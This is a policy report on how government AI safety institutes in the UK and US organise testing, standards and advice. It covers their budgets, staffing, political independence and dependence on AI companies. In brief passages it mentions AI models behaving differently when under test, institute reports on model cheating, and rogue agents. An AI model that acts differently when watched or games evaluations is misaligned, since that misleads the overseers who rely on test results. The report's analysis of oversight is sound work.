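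By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, date the new law to 11 October 1974 and the opening of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other took over energy research. The motives went beyond safety, as the Senate Committee on Government Operations also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together.

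The division did not immediately change attitudes. After about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission investigated the new regulator. Its report's section *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced regulation, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the AEC and presumably brought its habits with them.

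Unlike the AEC, AI safety institutes do not license anything, so they cannot approve a dangerous product. The US center comes closest to the AEC because it has a duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards. A center that tests American models while promoting American industry abroad has an obvious reason to want those models to test well.

#### The National Transportation Safety Board

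Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, inside the Department of Transportation, and made it fully independent in 1975. The board investigates accidents, decides their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. Congress separated it from the department because an investigation may have to blame a regulator. An investigator who worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, could hardly be trusted to report that the FAA had approved a bad design.

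The drawback is that regulators can ignore the NTSB's advice. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA could have required changes, but it settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

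The board has since had considerable influence without any power to regulate. It publishes its recommendations, and the law requires the transport secretary to reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department. Officials can refuse, but they must do so in writing and may have to explain why after another crash. The board also needs manufacturers' engineers to help it understand complicated machines. They can help gather facts and submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members decide the cause.

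An AI institute could copy much of this, including the duty to reply, but it usually has to ask for evidence that the NTSB could subpoena. It also often has to warn about harm that has not happened and may never happen, whereas the NTSB investigates after an accident, when everyone agrees that something went wrong.

#### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Union separated assessment from decisions after the "mad cow disease" crisis of the 1990s. Critics had accused the European Commission of letting political interests distort scientific judgments about infected beef. *Bio-objects' political capacity* describes how the EU then created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and placed it in Parma, far from the decision-makers in Brussels. The US National Research Council's distinction between assessment and management inspired this separation, but the council's report, known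 as the Red Book, had advised against moving assessors to a separate organisation.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in the food chain, and the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states decide what to do about them. EFSA judges the evidence for a maker's health claim about a food, but it does not authorise the claim or advise shoppers, according to *Nature of the evidence base and strengths, challenges and recommendations*. The same division applies to uncertainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* cites an international rule that assessors must describe the uncertainty, while the risk manager is responsible for deciding what it means for policy.

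Separating risk assessment from risk management has not ended the arguments. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* reports that critics have accused EFSA of secrecy and politicised opinions on genetically modified food and feed. The European Medicines Agency, which also advises the Commission, has not faced the same criticism over biomedicine. The paper attributes the difference partly to how national governments take part in the assessments. Assessors and managers can also be kept too far apart. EFSA's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), requires cooperation to keep assessment, management and communication coherent. *Mapping Interactions Within EU Food and Feed Risk Analysis* finds that scholars and policymakers still want to know how well assessors and managers work together.

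EFSA is a poor model for AI in one important respect, because it mostly reviews studies that others have done. It has no laboratories and does no new research, as its *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management* explains. A frontier model in its first week may have no outside studies to review. A company that wants EU approval for a food additive also has to submit its data, whereas an AI company can usually release a model without an institute having seen it.

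#### The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes cars into walls, analyses and publishes the results, and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press describes in its comparison with AI testing. It can also order recalls. Congress wanted rules based on evidence from real crashes, and the arrangement has lasted since 1970.

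Airbags show both the strength and the weakness of the arrangement. NHTSA's standard required cars to protect a dummy the size of an average man, without a seat belt, in a fast frontal crash. Manufacturers met it with powerful airbags, which saved thousands of lives but also killed children and small adults in slow crashes they would otherwise have survived. The cars had passed because the test did not include the people most at risk. NHTSA attributed about 290 deaths to the airbags between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before 1998.

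NHTSA itself collected the evidence of these deaths and corrected the standard. In 1997 it allowed weaker airbags, and in 2000 it required tests with dummies representing small women and children. It was also under pressure from the NTSB, which had no stake in the standard. The NTSB had studied crashes involving children and in 1996 urged NHTSA to change its tests. A body that tests against its own standard can correct itself, but it seems to help if someone else can examine the failures too.

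Cars are much easier to test than AI models. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer, so the manufacturer cannot prepare a special version, and a crash test from last year is still informative. An AI institute also has to expect models to behave differently under test. This is rare in cars, although Volkswagen's diesel cars did it in emissions tests.

### Which pairs conflict most

The US Atomic Energy Commission's most damaging conflict was between regulating the safety of nuclear power and promoting it. An AI safety institute can avoid that conflict by leaving the promotion of AI to someone else. Of testing, standards and advice, testing and advice probably conflict most, especially when the institute advises the company whose model it is testing. The company controls access to the model, so the institute could soften its advice to keep that access, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

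Testing and setting standards also conflict, but the damage is easier to repair if the tests and standards are public. Outsiders could see what NHTSA's test measured and compare it with who was dying in crashes. Setting standards and advising conflict least. An institute may recommend that ministers turn its own standard into law, but the ministers can ask companies and other experts first.

None of this justifies splitting a small institute into three. Testers and advisers need each other more than food assessors need the European Commission, because models change every few months and the evidence is new each time. Internal procedures can deal with much of the conflict.

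Separate teams would help most with advice to companies, because the people who help a developer repair a safeguard should not also judge the repair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends several further rules from established auditing regimes, including a public register of interests and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It adds that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, so a register might reveal many conflicts. However, separate teams still share a director, who needs access to the company's next model.

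When an institute publishes its methods, others can find mistakes it would prefer to overlook. Some tests have to stay secret because publishing them would give attackers too much information, but independent scientists with security clearance could review those. The US center has largely stopped publishing its assessments, so its methods now get much less outside scrutiny.

The easiest safeguard is to separate findings from recommendations. Testers could write up and sign their findings before anyone drafts advice, and the institute could then put the advice in a separate document under a different name. The findings should also record what the company refused to provide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding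 information.

These procedures would be too weak for an institute that could also block a release or fine a company. Australia seems to have accepted this. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for compulsory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce them, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation. If Parliament passes the law in that form, the institute's staff could criticise a company with less fear of losing access to its next model.

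## What staff and money does each function need?

An institute can keep its testers apart from its advisers only if it has enough of both. The UK AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. Transformer reported in July that it had more than three times as many staff as the US center. If both counts cover the same kinds of staff, the US center has fewer than 70.

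### Current budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government gave it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. That would last just over three and a half years at the current rate.

Congress gave the US center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brought the center's total for 2026 to about $15 million.

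The fund's support for the center's work began in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) gives a total of $13.8 million for the Commerce and Energy departments together. Representative Haley Stevens welcomed the money as a "one-time grant" but said the institute needed consistent appropriations, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The money will run out whether it is a loan or a grant, and Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte failed to get another $10 million they requested that year.

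Published comparisons of the UK institute and the American center differ because they count the American money differently. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American level, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million. That is 5.9 times the $15 million the center could spend in 2026 and 8.8 times the $10 million Congress regularly provides. Both ratios may understate the gap, because the UK institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

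### The £500 million in Britain's 2026 Budget

10 Downing Street said that the Budget had added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the security of public services such as schools and hospitals. The UK institute gets £120 million of this for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Testing therefore gets at most 24% of the total, and probably much less.

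Downing Street gave no breakdown, but the amounts in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) come close to £500 million.

| Budget line | Amount | Does it pay for testing frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £120m | Yes, along with research and standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | No; it pays for detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
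| Cyber defences | £154m | No |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | No; it will investigate incidents involving rogue agents |
| Total | £479m | |

This total is correct only if the £154 million includes two projects that techUK lists separately: a £60 million Cyber Shield and a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in the country's systems.

The Treasury also did not say how many years the institute's £120 million has to last. The money would raise the annual budget from £66 million to about £106 million if spread over three years, or almost triple it if spent in one.

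### Proposals for the US center

A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give the center $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, expects the center to need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reported. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules that kept the committee from exceeding $20 million.

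Two outside estimates are closer to Obernolte's figure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Both groups were arguing for a bigger center, so their figures may be high.

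Industry has also supported larger budgets. techUK, which represents British technology companies, had asked for the UK institute's budget increase. By August, OpenAI, whose models the US center tests, had urged American policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

### What each function uses up

Testing is the most expensive function because it needs a lot of equipment and people with rare skills, whom AI companies also want to hire. The UK AI Security Institute wants red-team researchers who have trained or evaluated large language models, have published at leading conferences and can write good research code, according to its September 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*.

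Computing adds to the cost. When the UK institute ran Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, it allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens for one model on one test. Comparisons with older models would add to that total. Secure facilities can cost even more. The Federation of American Scientists' plan, which includes dedicated high-security computing, has a set-up cost larger than its annual budget.

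Standards work needs much less equipment, but it takes a long time. If a specialist spends a third of their time on one standard for three years, that adds up to one working year, which even a small institute could afford. Keeping the same person for all three years is harder, and it matters because a replacement would have to learn why the committee rejected earlier wording and win the trust of the other delegates.

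Advice takes the fewest people, but they have to understand both the technology and the government. In its *Strategy Lead* advertisement, the AI Security Institute asked for a "seasoned Whitehall operator", an experienced British civil servant, who could support ministers and explain technical work to them. Two directors signed the November letter to Burnham.

The small number of advisers is a little misleading, however, because that letter drew on three years of the institute's research. An institute can advise cheaply if it already tests models or can get another institute's results. Without either, two well-connected advisers would mostly pass on what companies told them.

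### An illustrative budget for testing

Suppose the US center spends $7 million of a $10 million budget on 25 staff, at $280,000 each including benefits and overheads, and the rest on computing, facilities and other expenses. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the center has 1,125 person-weeks. An evaluation that takes six people three weeks uses 18 person-weeks, so the center could complete about 62 evaluations a year if its staff did nothing else, or 31 if they spent half their time on standards and advice.

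These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the size of an evaluation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people each kind of test would need within one to three years if the risks of AI proved high. The table applies some of these estimates to the same 25 staff, counting a month as four weeks and rounding down.

| Type of evaluation | Person-weeks each | Evaluations a year, all staff time | Evaluations a year, half of staff time |
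|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark, 3 people for a week | 3 | 375 | 187 |
| Illustrative evaluation, 6 people for three weeks | 18 | 62 | 31 |
| Expert red teaming, 10 people for a month | 40 | 28 | 14 |
| Expert red teaming, 100 people for a month | 400 | 2 | 1 |

A center with 25 staff could not run the largest test without borrowing people. It could run hundreds of benchmarks, but these provide the least evidence about whether a model can carry out an attack.

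The salary figure is also an assumption. A mid-level researcher at the UK institute costs about £128,000 in pay and pension contributions, or $170,000 at the same exchange rate. At that rate, $7 million would pay for 41 people, who could complete about 102 of the illustrative evaluations. But the $170,000 excludes offices and employer's taxes, and the US center has to recruit in a more expensive market.

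Real institutes seem to work more slowly than the example. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or roughly 23 a year. The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by July, when DSIT (2026) published its annual report, or about one a month since the institute's founding. The two totals are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations and the British staff also do a lot of research. Testers also have to build the tests, fix broken ones and read transcripts by hand, and a calculation based on finished evaluations can easily leave that time out.

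The other $3 million a year is even tighter. A center that spent none of it on computing or offices would still need more than 50 years to pay for the cheapest version of the Federation of American Scientists' set-up plan. A center of this size has to borrow secure facilities from other agencies or do without them.

### The estimate of hundreds of staff

If the center kept the same proportions, $20 million would pay for 50 staff and $100 million for 250. Stein and colleagues also concluded that a public body might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

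One estimate is based on the number of government staff who audit other high-risk industries in the United States. Aviation has about 1,820 by this count, for an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or roughly 29 for every billion dollars. Applying that ratio to the American advanced AI industry, which the estimate values at $25 billion in 2024, gives 600 to 900 staff. The same method gives 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 1,250 to 2,000 based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and fewer than 30 based on each of accounting, credit ratings and radio devices.

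The answer therefore depends on which industry AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues favoured comparisons with aviation and nuclear power because the possible harms are serious, much of the information is sensitive and a few companies dominate. This is reasonable, but they calculated their nuclear figure by dividing just 36 actual staff by a revenue figure that rests on several assumptions.

The study calls its result a "first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledges that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. If AI revenue doubled, the staffing estimate would double too, even if the same companies released the same number of models. The study also did not measure whether the existing regulators had enough people or did their jobs well.

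Another limitation is that the estimate covers audits of companies' management and security as well as their models, and neither the British nor the American government has given its institute all of that work. "Hundreds" is a plausible size for a national auditing regime, but the UK institute has done useful testing with far fewer technical staff.

The mix of staff may matter as much as the total. In the aviation and medical device regulators that Stein and colleagues examined, 70% to 90% of the relevant staff were technical. At the UK institute, the share is a little over half, and the rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. A body that advises ministers and negotiates with companies probably needs more non-technical staff than one that only inspects products.

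### Pay and special hiring rules

The UK institute can offer most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year because their roles are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. The top salary combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Even if all 200 staff earned that much, their pay and pension contributions would cost about £33 million, half of the annual budget. Unlike the center in the example, the institute therefore has a lot left for computing, grants and other costs.

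The British institute's top salary is about $193,000. Stein and colleagues found that deep-learning software engineers earned an average of $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024, so the institute can compete with ordinary technology employers. Frontier developers pay their best researchers far more and also give them shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has still attracted top technical people while paying less than the private sector. Recruits get early access to unreleased models, time for their own research and a chance to influence the government.

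Slow hiring was another obstacle. British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, while leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The commission regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. It piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of specialists for agreed types of role without seeking approval for each hire.

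The institute had to give these candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly to the commission, which publishes the senior appointments. After the pilot went well, the commission allowed more exceptions and offered the same approach to other organisations.

These appointments are temporary. For instance, the institute appointed a head of testing for 24 months, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). Two years is long enough to run many evaluations, but someone on the same terms could leave before a standards committee finishes its text. An institute that wants to lead on standards also needs some permanent specialists.

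American officials describe similar problems. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", which would have the same drawback for standards work. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments, and proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts.

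According to NIST, the US center also requires staff to work in person and to be American citizens, which rules out many foreign researchers at American AI companies. The UK institute may be able to hire people of any nationality. The US center does have a strong reputation and an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But researchers build their careers on published work, so the administration's June decision to stop the center from publishing its assessments has probably made recruitment harder.

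### Departures from the US center

The center has had trouble keeping a director. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became the center's acting director, and it still had no permanent leader in November.

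More money alone would not solve this problem. It could pay for more testers, but a researcher deciding whether to leave a company would also want to know who would be in charge and whether the job would last. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House involves a small share of the staff, but the center has fewer than 70 people and no permanent director, so it may have few others who can both judge a test and explain it to a minister or a president's adviser.

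## How independent are institutes from ministers and from AI companies?

Anyone who relies on an institute's findings needs to know who could have changed or blocked them. "Independence" is too vague to check, but it breaks down into five questions that mostly have public answers:

- Who appoints and dismisses the head? A director who can lose the job overnight may avoid unwelcome findings.
- Who sets the work programme? Nobody reports on a risk that nobody has studied.
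- Who approves publication? Outsiders can check only what they can read.
- Who controls the budget? A government can shrink an institute without ever disputing its results.
- Who controls access to models? Testers can't examine a model they don't have.

A body can be independent in some of these respects but not in others. The Office of Technology Assessment controlled its own publications, and refused when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw its paper on missile defence. But it depended on Congress for its budget, and Congress closed it.

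The table applies the questions to the British and American institutes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Head | The Cabinet Office, under civil service rules | The Commerce Department formally; the White House in practice |
| Work programme | Ministers, who narrowed it in 2025 and added to it in 2026 | The commerce secretary, with growing White House involvement |
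| Publication | The institute publishes test results; the prime minister had its November letter released | NIST, but White House officials halted model assessments in June 2026 |
| Budget | The Treasury, partly in settlements that cover several years | Congress, one year at a time |
| Access to models | Developers, and indirectly the US government | Developers, except for open-weight models |

Neither institute is very independent by this test. British directors have some protection, because ministers do not normally hire or dismiss civil servants themselves. The American institute's budget is a little safer, because Congress can fund work that the White House dislikes. Otherwise, politicians have similar powers over both institutes. The White House used most of its powers in 2026, while British ministers were more restrained.

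### The White House and the US center in 2026

In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days as the center's director. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help him manage the center. CNA described the invitation in October, relaying a report that cited a senior Commerce official.

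In May the center announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The agreements stayed in force, and the center went on testing models.

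In June, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the new order. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted the government to give security more weight when evaluating models. Some of their colleagues resented it because they thought it gave a new group work the center was already doing. A national security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center.

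NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July despite the halt. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so a report on its weaknesses did not embarrass any American company. In November the Associated Press reported that the center had still not resumed publishing its research, five months after a halt that had looked temporary.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. His unexplained departure is weak evidence of political pressure, but it left the center with an acting director who also had to run all of NIST.

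Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Its members had some leverage because they set the center's budget, and a House committee had already approved a bill to give the center a basis in law. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center in November.

In October there was a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said this was because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee, because on paper the center still answers to NIST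 and the commerce secretary.

### Influence and interference

The administration's explanation is plausible, because the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models. If its staff reported to the people who make such decisions, they would at least have a chance to explain a result before anyone acted on it. But the administration had itself added to the confusion. The White House removed a director, Lutnick invited two White House officials to share the center's management, and Trump's executive order seems to have given some of the center's work to a new group.

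Supporters of the move also hope it will bring the center more attention and money. They have some evidence for this, since Kratsios told Congress in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported. But he can only ask for a larger budget, which Congress has to approve.

Critics fear that officials will alter the center's findings or withhold them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates AI policy. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects to the administration treating model safety as a matter of national security. He thinks this approach serves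 to justify secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

The government has already withheld findings, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered one. The halt on publication makes alteration harder to detect. When the center published its assessments, an official who softened a result risked researchers testing the same model and getting a different answer. Only the center's own staff would notice a change to a private report.

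However, the critics may be wrong about who benefits. The June halt came from officials who wanted stricter attention to security, and OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the center's power. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI, warned that too much testing by anyone could slow innovation. OpenAI may prefer testers it knows to security agencies that might delay its products. If so, its support reflects well on the center's competence but is little evidence of whether the center is independent.

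### The UK institute's place in government

On his first day in office in July 2026, Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had housed the UK institute since its founding. Most of DSIT's work went to a new business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office instead, so the DSIT label on its website is out of date.

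The Cabinet Office also took over the government's AI strategy and the job of getting public bodies to use AI. Its *Machinery of Government changes* describes a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. Overseeing the institute while promoting AI creates a mild version of the conflict that damaged the US Atomic Energy Commission. If the institute found that outsiders could easily hijack an assistant that thousands of civil servants were about to start using, the department responsible for both would have a reason to keep the finding quiet. DSIT also promoted AI, so the conflict is not new, but the department facing it is now much closer to the prime minister.

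The move showed how little say the institute has over its own position. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision to break up DSIT "a big mistake". However, AI is now better represented among ministers, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet. But he works jointly for the Cabinet Office and the business department, so he also has to promote the industry.

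Some senior staff have also worked for both the institute and the prime minister. From August 2025, Jade Leung divided her time between Downing Street and her job as the institute's chief technology officer. As an adviser, she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and her duties included helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The link with the centre of government has therefore continued.

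The closeness that gives British advice its influence also gives the prime minister a good deal of control over it. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* records that he asked the institute to publish its November letter, and announces what it would publish next. He could presumably have kept the letter private if it had criticised his policy. The institute seems to have more freedom with its test results. It regularly publishes them itself, and its report on the July incident described its own mistakes in embarrassing detail. But this freedom seems to rest mainly on custom, and a less tolerant minister could end it.

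### What the 2025 change of name removed

British ministers have used their control over the institute's work programme most openly. When the institute launched in November 2023, the UK government said it would explore "all the risks", including social harms such as bias and misinformation, as well as the loss of human control.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in a speech in Munich. He said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). That day's press release, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, confirmed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would keep working on weapons, cyberattacks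 and loss of control. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This is consistent with its first technical results, which had not covered bias. The new name mostly removed subjects that the institute was allowed to study but had not prioritised. But if a chatbot used by a benefits office treated some claimants unfairly, the institute could now say that the problem was outside its remit.

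The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of technology companies, thinks such uses carry serious risks because the models have security flaws. The partnership was meant to assess risks, so it doesn't show that the UK institute was helping to build weapons. But an institute that works closely with the armed forces may find it awkward to say that a model is unfit for them.

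Kyle needed no vote in Parliament for any of these changes. Ten days later, he explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). Lutnick rewrote the US center's tasks just as easily four months later. In both countries, one minister could decide which dangers of AI the government's experts would study.

### Dependence on AI companies

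Taxpayers fund both institutes, so companies' influence comes mainly through access, staff and information.

#### Voluntary access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament, Burnham replied in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI. The Cabinet Office then said that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That statement left unclear whether the institute had received Anthropic's model.

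Anthropic may not have had a free choice, because the White House asked companies that autumn to temporarily withhold new models from the institute. There had already been a warning in June. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw Mythos and Fable from everyone except American citizens. In the same debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. A British tester can therefore lose access because of a US government decision, even if it has excellent relations with the developer.

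#### Staff from AI companies

People who have built frontier models are often the best at finding flaws in them. The New York Times reported that the UK institute recruits from technology companies as well as universities and the intelligence agencies. Paul Christiano, the US center's head of AI safety, once worked at OpenAI.

Former employees may still have friends or shares in a company, and staff on two-year appointments may hope to work for one next, so they might unintentionally give a developer the benefit of the doubt. If officials dismissed Burns partly because they disliked Anthropic, his former job also made the center more vulnerable to politics, even though he had hardly had time to favour anyone.

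#### Confidentiality

Developers will not share an unreleased model unless the institute protects their trade secrets. Testers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak private until the company has fixed it. But secrecy can protect a company's reputation as well as the public. By January 2026 the UK institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur. Its figures on jailbreaks covered 22 models without naming them, so a hospital could learn that every model had weaknesses but not which one to avoid.

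The institute has since become more open. It published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its reports on cheating and on the July incident. These reports are decent evidence that companies have not captured the institute, since they must have been unwelcome to both companies.

#### The case for close relations

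Defenders of the institutes reply that testing would be impossible without these relationships. Kyle said in Munich that the British work was "rooted in" partnerships with companies. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that close collaboration had let the institute test more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). It was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

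Araujo and colleagues accept that cooperation is essential for testing models during development, when a company can still add safeguards before release. But they also describe the fear of regulatory capture, in which the people overseeing an industry start to serve its interests. In particular, a voluntary arrangement that seems to work may make governments less willing to pass laws. In the Lords debate, the minister who praised collaboration also declined to speculate about legislation. This is only weak evidence for the concern, since governments have many other reasons to avoid regulating a fast-growing industry.

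The defenders are right that an institute without legal powers needs good relations with developers. But this dependence could still be harmful, even if it is useful. The number of models an institute has tested also doesn't measure how frankly it reported on them.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes limit the danger by being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies. An institute could be more transparent by publishing the terms of each agreement with a company, including how long it had the model and whether the company could object to publication of the results. Readers could then judge how much to trust a favourable result.

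### Which functions suffer most

Political control does the most damage to advice. A director who fears dismissal can leave a warning out of a private briefing, and nobody else will know. Testing leaves more evidence, such as transcripts and scores, and another institute can sometimes repeat the work. For example, the British and American institutes both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if either government had distorted its own institute's results, comparing the two sets might have revealed it.

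Ministers' control over the work programme is more harmful to testing, because an institute that never measures a risk has no findings about it to publish or share. Control over publication affects the public's use of test results more than the government's. Cairncross can still read the center's assessments, but a company choosing between two models cannot. Budget cuts would also affect testing first, since it costs the most.

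Political control seems to affect standards work least. While the center's assessments remained unpublished, NIST kept issuing guidelines, including the October practices on AI incidents and the November draft on uplift. Anyone can read a draft guideline and object to it, so a politically motivated change would be fairly easy to spot. A government can still neglect a guideline it dislikes, as may have happened with the one on misuse.

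Dependence on companies harms testing most, because a developer can stop a test by withholding the model. Advice about that developer suffers next, since the institute would have to rely on the company's own account of its most advanced systems. Standards writers can manage longer without early access, but they still need to know how developers train and monitor their models. If only the companies can tell them, the resulting standard may require little more than companies already do.

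## Do institutes need legal powers?

If a developer declines to hand over a model, the British and American institutes can only ask again. People who want to change this often call for "legal powers", but a legislature could make any of four changes without the others:

- found the institute in statute, so that a minister cannot close it or rewrite its tasks alone;
- give it a right of access to models, with penalties for companies that refuse;
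- oblige companies to respond to its findings, even if only to explain why they disagree;
- let someone block a release because of what the institute found.

| Legal change | Effect on testing | Effect on standards | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Steadier staff and budget, but no extra models | More time to finish long projects | Some protection for unwelcome warnings |
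| Right of access | Companies can't choose which models to submit | Better knowledge of how developers work | Less reliance on companies' own figures |
| Duty to respond | A written answer to each finding | Evidence of which practices companies reject, and why | Ministers know what the company plans to do |
| Power to block | Companies contest methods, because each result could cost them a launch | A test method becomes a pass mark | Advice becomes hard to separate from a decision |

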